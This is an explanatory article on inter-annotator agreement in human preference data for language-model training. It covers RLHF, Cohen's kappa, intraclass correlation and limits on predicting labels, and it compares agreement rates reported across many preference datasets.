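# Inter-annotator agreement as a measure of usable signal in human judgment

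## What is inter-annotator agreement, and why does it matter for training AI on human judgment?

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which people who judge the same items separately make the same judgments. Psychologists and linguists have measured it for decades. AI researchers have also reported and debated it since developers began training language models on people's opinions of the models' answers.

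Suppose someone asks a language model, "Is a gold or silver necklace better for a gift?" One answer is a 356-word numbered list of factors to consider. Another takes 53 words and amounts to "it depends on the person". The people who compared these two answers disagreed about which was better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines two large collections of such comparisons to find out why people disagree, and it attributes this disagreement to length. Neither choice is obviously a mistake, because a person who wants help choosing has a reason to pick the long answer, and a person who finds a numbered list absurd for a necklace has a reason to pick the short one.

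### What raters do, and what training does with it

A rater (also called an annotator or labeler) is a person who judges items by following given instructions. For language models, an item is usually a prompt with two responses, and the rater's judgment of which response is better is called a pairwise preference.

The instructions given to raters can be long. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes over 40,000 pairs of responses compared by more than 6,400 raters. Three to five people judged each pair independently on a six-step scale, which ran from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other and had no midpoint. They could also declare both responses invalid. Before choosing, a rater scored each response on correctness, clarity, length, complexity of language and overall helpfulness, and the guidelines put helpfulness first when these criteria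 conflicted. Raters could search the web to check a claim but could not consult a language model. Science questions went to people with a relevant degree, and code went to people who had worked as software engineers.

The final record of a rater's judgment is a number and a sentence or two. In a sample record from the catalogue of NVIDIA, the chip maker that released the data, one rater comparing two coding answers gave a −1, for "slightly better", and explained that the first response "needs some improvements but is closer to the expected result". The overall preference in the record is −2, so at least one other rater must have had a stronger preference. The record doesn't show what the rater meant by "the expected result".

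Training turns these numbers into a model's behavior in two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, which gives any response a score. In the common version, if responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean 50%, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Fitting adjusts the scores so that these predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible. In the second stage, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes the language model more likely to produce the kinds that score highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

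The raters take no part in the second stage, but it spreads their habits across many more examples than they judged. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, reports in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 50,000 human comparisons and about 300,000 episodes of training. Disagreement among raters can also be lost before training begins. Developers commonly keep only the majority's choice, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a three-to-one split and a unanimous vote produce the same label.

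### Judging and doing

The usual reason for asking people to judge answers, rather than write good ones for the model to copy, is that judging a piece of work is easier than producing work of the same quality. The size of this difference is called the generation–verification gap. For example, a diner who couldn't cook a risotto can still taste that one is gluey, and can usually say which of two is better.

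*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of gap, and although the paper is mainly about language models, the distinctions also apply to people. A factual gap separates recognizing a name on a list from recalling it unprompted. A computational gap separates checking a finished solution from finding one. An aesthetic gap separates recognizing Shakespeare's brilliance from being able to write like him. Facts and computations have correct answers, so researchers can measure both sides of the gap, but aesthetic quality is harder to measure this way. This is a problem for preference training because aesthetic tasks are among those that depend on human feedback. Wang and colleagues give an engaging story as their example of a task that still needs it.

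Judging work is easier than producing it in some tasks but not in others. Leike points out that comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one, but signing your name is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is your signature. He also mentions food supplements, which most buyers can't assess because doing so takes laboratory equipment. So the fact that judging is easier than producing in one task is only weak evidence that it is easier in another.

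Where the gap exists, it is an argument for training on people's judgments when they demonstrate a task badly. The two things that spoil a demonstration both seem to do less harm to a judgment.

One is limited skill. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) observes that demonstrations help only where somebody can supply good ones, and that a learner that imitates them struggles to outperform the demonstrator. People can give feedback on the learner's own attempts even if their own performance is far from the best possible. Our diner's demonstrations would teach a model to make gluey risotto, but his choices between pairs of the model's attempts could lead it to a dish he could never cook, provided some attempts are that good and he can taste the difference.

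The other is the effort required. Responses in the HelpSteer3 collection average about 1,700 characters, and those to coding questions about 2,100. A demonstrator would have to write that much good text for every prompt, while a rater reads two such responses and explains the choice in at most fifty words. People who are tired or poorly paid cut corners in either job. A demonstrator's shortcuts end up in the text that the model copies, but a careless comparison spoils one choice among thousands, and other raters may outvote it.

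This is a decent argument, but judgments carry less information than demonstrations. A bare choice between two responses carries at most one bit, while a demonstration is a whole worked answer, so training on judgments needs a lot of them. The argument also assumes that the rater has enough skill to see which response is better. If checking a proof takes nearly as much skill as writing it, judging loses most of its advantage.

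### Checking one judge against another

Whether raters meet that condition has to be tested, and for many tasks there is no direct way to test it. With arithmetic problems, a researcher could check the raters' answers against an answer key. No key exists for the necklace question, and for a long report on an unsettled subject, a trustworthy key might cost more than all the labels put together. Often the only way to check a rater's judgments is to compare them with another rater's.

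Two raters who flipped coins would agree on about half of all two-way choices. If raters work separately and agree much more often than that, something in the responses must be influencing them both. We naturally suppose that it is quality, and Leike goes further, counting agreement among conference reviewers as evidence that research is easier to evaluate than to do.

In practice, agreement often takes the place of the missing answer key. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons of machine-written research reports, each labeled by three experts. Any two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. The paper treats that figure as a practical upper bound for a model trained on the labels. Since its own model predicts 65.68% of them, it attributes most of the remaining error to ambiguous cases rather than to the model.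 That conclusion relies heavily on the agreement rate, which isn't a strict bound, because a model that always sides with the majority can match individual raters more often than they match each other.

The value of an agreement rate depends on why raters agree and why they disagree. When two raters disagree, at least one of them may have made a mistake, such as misreading a sentence, clicking the wrong button or stopping too early. They may also have read both responses carefully and want different things, as with the necklace. Or the question may have been unclear, so that each rater judged the responses against a different reading of it. Zhang and colleagues give an example of an unclear question, in which a user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, which is a database program. One response announces that it is a PostgreSQL server, robust and scalable. The other prints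 the server's command prompt and waits. Both are reasonable ways to follow the instruction, and which is better depends on what the user wanted.

Adding raters helps when disagreement comes from slips, which are mostly random and tend to cancel out. When raters differ in taste, adding more of them only measures the split more exactly. An unclear question needs rewriting. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) sorts the sources of disagreement into features of the data, the task and the annotators. It also makes a related distinction between random variation and systematic variation, the kind that a model could learn to predict.

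A label doesn't show why an annotator chose it. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) tried to find out by recording how people read. Their 300 participants saw blurred text and moved the mouse over the words to reveal them. One prompt asked for "interesting flavorings" to mix into beef patties. One response suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix, while the other drifted into the claim that the most interesting thing about mayonnaise is its use as a weapon. One participant lingered on that odd phrase, then chose the response containing it. The choice could have come from a slip, a taste for the absurd, or a very literal reading of "interesting".

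The same recordings show that participants skipped more and more words towards the end of a response, especially the one they rejected, so they may have misjudged some responses by missing a flaw or a redeeming detail in the last lines. But pairs of raters who disagreed had covered about as much of the text as pairs who agreed (57% and 58% of the words), which suggests that skimming wasn't the main source of disagreement in that study.

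Asking the same person twice is a cleaner test for slips. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an experiment in which people compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them came back three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The questions were their own, and tastes don't usually change much in three days, so clashing tastes or misunderstood questions probably don't explain the other 24. Some of those may not be slips either, because the scale included "about the same" and a faint preference can easily become a tie. People repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better", but only 59% of those marked "slightly better". These figures are rough because only ten people took part, but they mean that two raters would sometimes disagree even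 if the second were a copy of the first.

Agreement is ambiguous too. Even when it isn't luck, two raters who agree may both be right, or the same thing may have misled them both. Length could easily do this. In that same experiment, the number of headings and the relative length predicted which response people chose better than anything about how well the response used the available information about the person. Longer answers with more headings may really have been better, but we can't tell from the data. If two raters both mistake length for thoroughness, though, they will agree about the necklace largely because of length.

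Psychologists distinguish between the reliability and validity of a judgment. A judgment is reliable to the extent that it would be the same with another rater or on another day. It is valid to the extent that it measures what people want it to measure, such as correctness or real quality. Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability. It is evidence of validity only if we also assume that the raters agree because they recognize quality, and agreement alone can't support that assumption.

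Agreement and usable signal can easily occur without each other. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, raters who consider two responses tied should lean slightly towards the shorter one. This sensible rule will make raters agree more often, but the extra agreement comes from the rule rather than from anything they noticed about quality. A rule to choose the longer response every time would bring agreement close to 100% and make the labels worthless as judgments. Conversely, two raters with opposite but perfectly consistent tastes could disagree about every pair, and each rater's labels would still be an excellent guide to that person's preferences.

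## How is agreement measured, and how much signal does a given figure represent?

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. If two people compare 100 pairs of answers and pick the same answer in 73 of them, their raw agreement is 73%. When more than two people judge each item, researchers usually average the agreement across every pair of raters.

Since coin-flippers would reach about 50%, what matters is how far the raters got beyond that. Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, expresses this as a fraction of the distance they could have covered:

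κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if they used each label as often as they really did, but assigned the labels without looking at the items. If both raters pick the first of two answers half the time, by chance they would both pick it on a quarter of the items and both reject it on another quarter, so chance agreement is 50%. For 73% agreement, κ is therefore (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. With four equally common labels, chance agreement is 25%, and raters who agree on 38% of items have κ = (0.38 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.17. κ is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for agreement below chance.

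*Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026) surveys the many measures related to κ. Fleiss' κ handles several raters per item by counting the agreeing pairs on each item and estimating chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels. Krippendorff's α is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it works with missing labels and numerical scales. Weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale.

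When raters use two labels equally often, κ equals 2A − 1, where A is raw agreement. In *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), two people judged whether an assistant should act on a user's remembered preference, such as drinking only hand-poured coffee, in 200 pairs of situations. Each pair had one situation where the preference applied and one where it didn't, so the two labels were about equally common. The raters agreed 99.25% of the time, and κ was 0.985, which matches the formula.

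### Ties, scales and lopsided labels

Most data are less tidy than this, and a researcher's choices about how to count can move the figure a long way.

The same opinions can produce different agreement rates depending on how a study handles ties. Suppose two raters compare 100 pairs of answers. They prefer the same answer on 60 pairs and opposite answers on 10. On 25 pairs one rater has a preference and the other sees a tie, and on the last 5 both see a tie. If only identical labels count as agreement, the rate is 65%. Giving half credit when one rater has a preference and the other sees a tie raises it to 77.5%. Excluding every pair with a tie leaves 60 agreements out of 70, or 86%. If the instructions had banned ties and the raters had flipped coins instead, the expected rate would have been 75%.

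The scale affects the agreement figure just as much. *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977) analyzes the diagnoses of two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who each sorted the same 149 Winnipeg patients into certain, probable, possible and doubtful cases of multiple sclerosis, based on their records. They chose the same category for 64 patients, or 43%, and κ was 0.208. The Winnipeg neurologist called many more cases certain (56% of patients, against 30% for his colleague), so many of the disagreements were about degree. If "certain" and "probable" count as a match, agreement rises to 68% and κ to 0.328. If any two neighboring categories count as a match, agreement is 86% and κ is 0.596.

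An agreement rate for a graded scale means little unless we know how close two scores had to be to count as agreeing. In *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023), practitioners scored how much various engineering practices affect a system's quality. Pairs of them gave identical scores 73.56% of the time, with a κ of 0.4. When scores one level apart also counted as agreement, the rate rose to 86.38% and κ to 0.69.

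For the same raw agreement, lopsided labels lower κ because they raise the chance agreement that it subtracts. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked raters to compare two actions, such as messages, that an AI agent might take on a user's behalf, and to mark whether each one leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task needed. Raters agreed 78.4% of the time on leaks and 75.8% of the time on omissions, but κ was 0.558 for leaks and only 0.120 for omissions.

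Raters marked an omission in only 16.5% of responses. Two raters who each marked 16.5% of responses at random would agree on 0.165² + 0.835² = 72% of them, mostly by leaving the same responses unmarked. The real raters' agreement was less than four percentage points higher.

Tamber and colleagues attribute the low κ largely to this base rate. This is correct as arithmetic, but the low κ also reflects a real weakness in the labels. Their figures imply that both raters marked an omission in about 4% of responses, only one did in 24%, and neither did in 71%. When one rater marked an omission, a second rater did so only about 27% of the time, not much more than the 16.5% expected by chance. Raters struggled to agree on omissions partly because they saw only the two responses and not the agent's long record of tool calls, so they often had to infer that something was missing from one response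 because it appeared in the other. The labels still had some value, since the majority's omission label matched the researchers' reference labels better than κ would suggest.

Other statistics give different results for the same data. Bennett's S, which predates κ, assumes that all labels are equally likely, and would give these omission labels 0.52. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement in a way that is less sensitive to lopsided labels. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) deals with the problem by reporting raw agreement next to κ and α. Reporting how often raters used each label helps even more, because readers can then work out who agreed about what, as we did for the omissions.

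### Is a κ of 0.46 good?

Researchers often translate κ into words, usually with a scale from Landis and Koch, who called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They wanted consistent names for describing the agreement between the two neurologists in their example, and they described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

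Other authorities have drawn the lines elsewhere. A κ of 0.46 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale and "fair to good" on the statistician Joseph Fleiss's. A common rule for α in content analysis requires at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions, so researchers following it would discard data with an α of 0.46. *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* points out that what counts as good agreement depends on what the assessment is for. A κ of 0.46 would be alarming if two doctors were deciding whether to operate, but it might be fine for finding the better of two chatbots from 10,000 comparisons.

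Terms such as "moderate" and "substantial" can also mislead because κ depends on the number of labels as well as on the raters' accuracy. Suppose raters choose the correct label 85% of the time, their errors are independent and fall evenly on the wrong labels, and all labels are equally common. With two labels, they agree 74.5% of the time and κ is 0.49, which is "moderate". With ten labels and the same accuracy, they agree slightly less often, 72.5% of the time, but κ is 0.69, which is "substantial".

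### From an agreement rate to the signal in a label

When raters choose between two options, we can use raw agreement to work out how well anyone could predict a single rater's label, which is more useful than describing the agreement with an adjective.

Each item has a preference share p, the fraction of all possible raters who would choose the first option. If we draw two raters at random, the chance that both choose the first option is p², and the chance that both choose the second is (1 − p)². Raw agreement over the whole set is the average of the sum:

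A = E[p² + (1 − p)²]

where E means the average over items. For example, an item that 90% of raters would judge the same way contributes 0.81 + 0.01 = 82% agreement.

Suppose we know p for every item and have to guess the label of one random rater. Our best guess is the label the majority prefers. This guess is right with probability m, the larger of p and 1 − p, so the best possible success rate is m averaged across items.

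The majority's choice matches a rater's label with probability at least A, the probability that two raters agree. Copying another rater's label succeeds with probability A, and the majority's choice is at least as good a guess on every item.

The upper limit takes a little algebra. If a is the agreement on a single item, then a = m² + (1 − m)², which rearranges to (2m − 1)² = 2a − 1. Averaged over all items, (2m − 1)² therefore equals 2A − 1. The average of some numbers is never more than the square root of the average of their squares, so the average of 2m − 1 is at most √(2A − 1). The best possible success rate must therefore lie between

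A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2.

This result restates an older one. Thomas Cover and Peter Hart studied a program that labels each new case by copying the label of the most similar case it has seen. With unlimited data, the most similar case is practically identical to the new one, so its label is like a second rater's opinion. They showed that the program's error rate is then at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error rate any method could achieve. *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* (Devroye, 1981) gives two proofs of this inequality. Replacing the program's error rate with 1 − A and solving for R gives the upper limit above.

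The agreement rate A is therefore the lowest value that the ceiling on prediction could have, though some people mistake it for the ceiling itself. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue against the same belief in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

### Two ways to agree 73% of the time

For A = 73%, the limits are 73% and 84%. Each limit corresponds to a very different set of items.

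If every item has the same 84/16 split, each rater chooses the favorite 84% of the time, so the best possible prediction is 84% accurate. Two raters agree when both choose the favorite (about 70% of the time) or both choose the other option (about 3%).

If raters are unanimous on 46% of items and their choices on the other 54% are coin flips, the best possible prediction is right 73% of the time. Two raters also agree 73% of the time, since they agree on all of the unanimous items and half of the coin flips (46% + 27%). The labels on the unanimous items perfectly predict what another rater would prefer, but more than half the labels in the set give no information about it.

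The same calculation for a lower and a higher rate gives:

| Raw agreement | κ, if labels are balanced | Best possible prediction of one label | If every item has the same split | If items are either unanimous or coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 0.26 | 63% to 75% | 75/25 | 26% unanimous, 74% coin flips |
| 73% | 0.46 | 73% to 84% | 84/16 | 46% unanimous, 54% coin flips |
| 81% | 0.62 | 81% to 89% | 89/11 | 62% unanimous, 38% coin flips |

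We can't tell from the agreement rate alone which kind of set we have, and real data probably fall somewhere in between. The difference matters to anyone who buys labels. If every item has an 84/16 split, asking more people will reveal the favorite on each one, but if 54% of the items are coin flips, buying more labels for those items wastes money.

A third rater doesn't help distinguish the two cases. Three people choosing between two options either all agree or split two to one, and a two-to-one split always contains exactly one agreeing pair out of three. So the pairwise agreement rate already determines how often all three agree. For A = 73%, all three agree on 59.5% of items, whether every item is 84/16 or the items are a mixture of unanimous ones and coin flips. Five raters do help, because three-to-two splits should make up about 18% of items if every item is 84/16, but about 34% in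 the mixture.

*TripScore* (2025), a paper on AI travel planning, shows how easily assumptions can determine an estimate of rater reliability. Pairs of raters using three labels agreed 71.69% of the time. The paper converts this into a "human reliability ceiling" of 83.9% by assuming that every rater has the same chance of giving the true label on every item and that errors are spread evenly over the other two labels. As a check, it uses this model to predict how often all three raters would agree, and the prediction closely matches the observed 59.0%.

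But other assumptions produce the same pairwise and three-way agreement rates. For example, raters could be unanimous on 48% of items, evenly split between two labels on 39%, and evenly split among all three on 13%. The best possible prediction would then be right only 72% of the time, and there is no reason in the two agreement rates to favor 84% over 72%.

Having five raters per item is better, but in a panel that small, the share who side with the majority is high even by chance. *TASTE* (2026) collects designers' preferences between pairs of AI-generated graphic designs, with five raters for each pair. On average, 74.1% of the raters sided with the majority. This looks similar to 73% raw agreement, but it's much weaker, because five people choosing between two designs always produce a majority and would average 68.75% on this measure if they chose at random. Depending on how the votes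 split, 74.1% corresponds to raw agreement between two raters of only 54% to 61%.

An item labeled by only a few people tends to look more one-sided than it is, so researchers who use small panels can overestimate the limit on how well labels can be predicted. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses a version of this problem for emotion labels and studies how the estimated limit depends on the estimation method.

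When raters split 50/50 on an item, they may all be choosing at random, half may firmly prefer one answer and half the other, or they may all think the answers are equally good but have to choose one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous two-way choices can't distinguish these possibilities, however many we collect.

Two changes to the procedure would separate raters who have no preference from raters who have firm but opposite ones. Letting raters declare a tie or abstain shows how many have no preference. Asking the same raters again shows how much of the disagreement is lasting, because people with firm preferences will repeat their own choices even when they disagree with each other. In their model, Saravanan and colleagues measure the lasting part by how much more often two different raters disagree than one rater disagrees with himself.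 In the experiment with ChatGPT histories described earlier, people repeated only 68% of their own choices. If two different people had also agreed 68% of the time on such a task, their disagreements would be no evidence of a difference in taste.

### What the limits assume

The limits hold only if raters come independently from a single pool, choose between exactly two options, and can't declare ties.

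Raters who receive the same help can lose their independence. In PrivacyAlign, raters recorded their own judgments, then saw an AI-written comparison of the two responses and could change their labels. The comparison gave no verdict on privacy or relevance, and it probably helped raters catch some oversights. But if it drew their attention to the same details, it may also have raised agreement above what independent raters would reach.

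The single pool matters because two particular raters may not be typical of it. Suppose one rater is always right and another is right 73% of the time. They agree on 73% of items, yet predictions of the first rater's labels could be more than 84% accurate.

The limits also assume that whoever predicts a label doesn't know which rater gave it. If 84% of people always prefer short answers and 16% always prefer long ones, the best prediction for an unknown rater is right 84% of the time, but a prediction for a known rater could be right every time.

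The calculation uses the true agreement rate, but researchers have only an estimate, so James recommends reporting confidence intervals. If two raters agree on 73 out of 100 items, the 95% interval runs from about 64% to 82%, which covers nearly the whole range of the table above. With 1,000 items, the interval narrows to about 70% to 76%.

### Numerical ratings and the square-root limit

When raters give scores instead of choosing between options, exact matches are too strict a test, since a 7 and an 8 out of ten nearly agree. Psychologists ask instead how much of the variation in scores comes from the items. They treat each rating as the sum of two parts, T + E. T is the item's "true score", which is the average that all possible raters would give it, and E is the error of this particular rating. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variance that comes from the true scores:

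ICC = Var(T) / (Var(T) + Var(E))

Suppose the true scores of a set of essays have a standard deviation of one point, and so do the raters' errors. The ICC is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the same raters, with errors of the same size, score essays whose true scores have a standard deviation of two points, the ICC is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. If the true scores have a standard deviation of half a point, it is 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2. So a low ICC may mean that the raters are erratic, or only that the items barely differ.

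Different versions of the ICC can give different answers for the same scores. If one rater gives three essays 2, 4 and 6 and another gives them 4, 6 and 8, an ICC for consistency is 1, because both raters rank the essays identically and put the same distances between them. An ICC for absolute agreement counts the two-point difference as error and comes to 0.67. Some versions also describe the average of several raters instead of a single rater, and those are higher when raters agree at all. James notes that researchers often treat an ICC above 0.75 as strong, but we can't interpret such a figure without knowing which version it is.

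Landis and Koch point out that the ICC and κ are closely related. When there are only two labels, coded 0 and 1, and the raters come from one pool, the two statistics are equal. A κ of 0.46 then means that 46% of the variance in the labels comes from differences between items.

Reliability also limits validity. Let Q be what the ratings should measure, such as the real quality of an essay. If a rating's error is unrelated to Q, only the T part of the rating can correlate with Q. The rating's correlation with Q is then T's correlation with Q multiplied by √ICC, which is the standard deviation of T divided by the standard deviation of the whole rating. Since no correlation can exceed 1, the rating's correlation with Q can't exceed the square root of its reliability.

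A single rater's scores can correlate with the truth at up to 0.71 when the ICC is 0.5, and at up to 0.5 when the ICC is 0.25. These limits are higher than the ICCs because two raters' scores both contain error, whereas the truth contains none. Low agreement between raters can therefore understate how well each one tracks quality.

The 84% in the table is the same limit expressed as accuracy. With balanced labels, a κ of 0.46 allows a correlation with the truth of at most √0.46 = 0.68, which is the correlation for a rater who answers a balanced two-way question correctly 84% of the time. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related result for any number of labels, assuming that one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. The average accuracy of a group of raters then can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, counting each rater's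 agreement with themselves as 100%. For a large group that agrees 73% of the time, the limit is about 85%.

These are all upper limits, and agreement gives no useful lower limit. If every item has an 84/16 split, the agreement rate is 73% whether the majority is always right or always wrong, but a typical rater is right 84% of the time in the first case and 16% in the second.

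## How often do people agree when they compare language-model outputs?

When two people compare a pair of answers from language models, they usually prefer the same one 60% to 80% of the time. In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked three doctoral students to compare 300 pairs of answers written in Chinese, and any two students agreed on 77% to 80% of the pairs. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* reports 71.4% agreement, with a κ of 0.43, among experts who compared machine-written research reports. At the low end, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report 59.4% agreement and a κ of 0.18 for 240 pairs of AI-generated videos in *IsoVRBench*. Videos aren't language-model outputs, but developers collect preferences between them in the same way and train reward models on the results.

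Two other recent papers report how often all the raters on a panel agreed. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked raters which of two models better played a character in a delicate social situation, such as a successful founder having coffee with a former colleague whose department is being cut. All three raters gave the same label 39% of the time. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents the UPHELD dataset, in which five people scored each of about 30,000 chatbot replies. All five gave the same score about 25% of the time.

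The older figures cover a similar range. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT in 2022 agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and a second group, whose labels OpenAI kept out of training, agreed 77.3%. In the same year, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers rating its assistant agreed only about 63% of the time. The table adds two datasets from 2023, MT-Bench and AlpacaFarm, and two from 2024, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. The ≈ sign marks a figure calculated from published ones.

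| Dataset | Year | Who judged | Options | Ties | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaP, Jin and colleagues | 2025 | 3 doctoral students | 3 | Allowed | 77% to 80% | ≈0.57 to 0.68 |
| Research reports, *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* | 2026 | 16 experts, 3 per pair | 2 | Banned | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Social Arena, Wang and colleagues | 2026 | Hired raters, 3 per pair | 4 | "Both good" and "both poor" | ≈57% | ≈0.31 |
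| IsoVRBench, Li and colleagues | 2026 | 3 rounds of judging | 2 | None | 59.4% | 0.18 |
| UPHELD, Subasic and colleagues | 2026 | Freelancers, 5 per reply | Scores, not a choice | Does not apply | 25% for all five | 0.33 |
| MultiPref | 2024 | Lay and expert raters | 5 | Allowed | — | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | Hired raters | Scores, not a choice | Does not apply | — | 0.389 (weighted) |
| MT-Bench | 2023 | Mostly graduate students | 3 | Counted, then left out | 63%, then 81% | — |
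| AlpacaFarm | 2023 | Crowdworkers | 2 | Banned | 66%, one rater against a majority | — |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | About 40 contractors | Ranking of 4 to 9 answers | Allowed | 72.6%; 77.3% in the second group | — |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | Researchers against crowdworkers | 2 | Weakest preferences left out of the training data | About 63% | ≈0.26 |

The rows in this table differ in which pairs people saw, which labels they could use, and which raters and pairs the researchers removed, so the table can't be used to rank the raters.

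### Close pairs and easy pairs

The same kind of judgment can produce almost any agreement rate, depending on how different the two outputs are. Besides the 240 comparisons in the table, Li and colleagues showed people pairs in which they had deliberately made one video worse, either by cutting it into six segments and shuffling them or by holding frames so that the motion stuttered. People picked the intended video in 347 of 360 judgments, or 96%. Two people with that accuracy who made mistakes independently would agree about 93% of the time.

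The 240 pairs with 59.4% agreement came from three versions of one video generator. The versions differed only in the reward model that guided the last stage of training, and none was much better than the others. In each match-up, the more popular version won 55% to 57% of the votes. Agreement ranged from 56% for the closest match-up to 63% for one of the others.

A check by Li and colleagues suggests that people weren't guessing on these pairs. In each round of judging, people compared all three versions on the same prompt. Random choices would go in a circle 25% of the time, with the first version preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The real choices did so in only 5 of 240 sets, or 2%. So the choices within a round nearly always put the three videos in a consistent order, but the order changed from one round to the next.

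Jin and colleagues chose their pairs in a way that favors agreement. They collected answers to each question from 65 models, the largest with over 400 times as many parameters as the smallest. Software then sorted the answers into five clusters by similarity and kept one from each, always including the answer from GPT-4, then a leading model. This made the two answers in a pair likely to differ in substance. GPT-4's answer appears in four of the ten possible pairs for each question, often against a much weaker model's. The six models in MT-Bench also varied widely, from GPT-4 to a small model not trained as an assistant.

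For the research reports, by contrast, reviewers and a language model first threw out those with obvious errors, muddled citations or shallow reasoning, and kept only the best two for each question. The paper's reason is that a reward model learns little from a pair with an obvious winner. An agreement rate of 71% on these pairs is more impressive than the same rate would be on a random mixture of good and bad reports.

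Developers who train a model on its own answers face the same difficulty, because the two answers often come from the same model or recent versions of it and so tend to share strengths and faults. Anthropic's crowdworkers often compared such similar answers in 2022. They had also written the requests themselves and knew what they wanted, while a researcher who read the conversation later had to work it out. The similarity of the answers and this difference in knowledge probably both helped lower agreement to 63%, which Anthropic itself called poor.

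For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Ranking four answers produces 6 comparisons, and ranking nine produces 36. Many of those 36 are easy because they pair an answer near the top of the ranking with one near the bottom. We can't tell how much this raised agreement, but an agreement rate from rankings isn't directly comparable to one from isolated pairs.

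### Putting different labels on a common footing

In MT-Bench, the agreement rate depends heavily on whether ties are counted. With ties as a third label, two people gave the same label 63% of the time. On the pairs where both had a preference, they agreed 81% of the time. People usually quote the 81% figure, which measures how often two people prefer the same output when both see a difference. The 63% figure is the better estimate of how often a second rater would repeat a label, because it includes ties.

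Jin and colleagues don't report κ for TaP, and its value depends on how often the students used each label, including ties. If they rarely declared ties and chose the two answers about equally often, κ was about 0.57. If they used all three labels equally often, it was about 0.68. Either value would be the highest in the table, apart from the κ for MT-Bench with ties excluded.

Social Arena needs more work, because its raters had four labels: the first answer is better, the second is better, both are good, or both are poor. Wang and colleagues report that all three raters agreed on 39.18% of items, exactly two agreed on 52.54%, and all three differed on 8.29%. Since a two-to-one split contains one agreeing pair out of three, raw agreement between two raters is

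0.3918 + 0.5254 / 3 = 0.567,

or about 57%.

Wang and colleagues compare their unanimity rate with what three people would achieve by picking among the four labels at random, which is 6.25%. The real rate is six times higher, and they take this as a sign of high consistency. But the raters didn't use the four labels equally. They chose the first answer in 39% of votes and the second in 44%, which leaves only 17% for the other two labels together. Three people who guessed with those habits would be unanimous 14% to 15% of the time, so the real raters did less than three times as well as chance. Two such guessers would agree about 36% or 37% of the time. That puts κ at

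(0.567 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) = 0.32,

or 0.31 with the higher chance figure.

When three people choose between two options, they are unanimous on a share (3A − 1) / 2 of the items, where A is raw agreement. The 59.4% raw agreement on the IsoVRBench videos therefore gives 39% unanimity, the same as in Social Arena. But three people flipping coins between two videos would be unanimous 25% of the time, so 39% is much less of an improvement over chance for the videos. Raw agreement is also misleading here, because it is slightly lower for Social Arena than for the videos (57% against 59%), while κ is much higher (0.31 against 0.18). A κ of 0.31 corresponds to about 66% agreement on a balanced choice between two options, so by this measure the Social Arena raters agreed somewhat less than the experts judging research reports and clearly more than the video raters.

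Raters were unanimous on 25% of items in UPHELD and 39% in Social Arena, but UPHELD used panels of five rather than three, and larger panels are less likely to be unanimous. If Social Arena's raters had split in the same proportions on every item, panels of five would have been unanimous on about 20% of items, or more if the split varied between items. So UPHELD's raters may have agreed with each other just as much as Social Arena's.

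For UPHELD, Subasic and colleagues showed raters a conversation, a professional writer's next reply, and a model's reply. Raters scored how closely the two replies matched in content and style, and said whether the model's reply was a reasonable way to continue, instead of choosing the better one. The dataset also includes random replies and reworded copies of the writer's reply, as a check on the raters. Raters agreed most on these obvious cases, so the average κ of 0.33 would presumably be a little lower without them.

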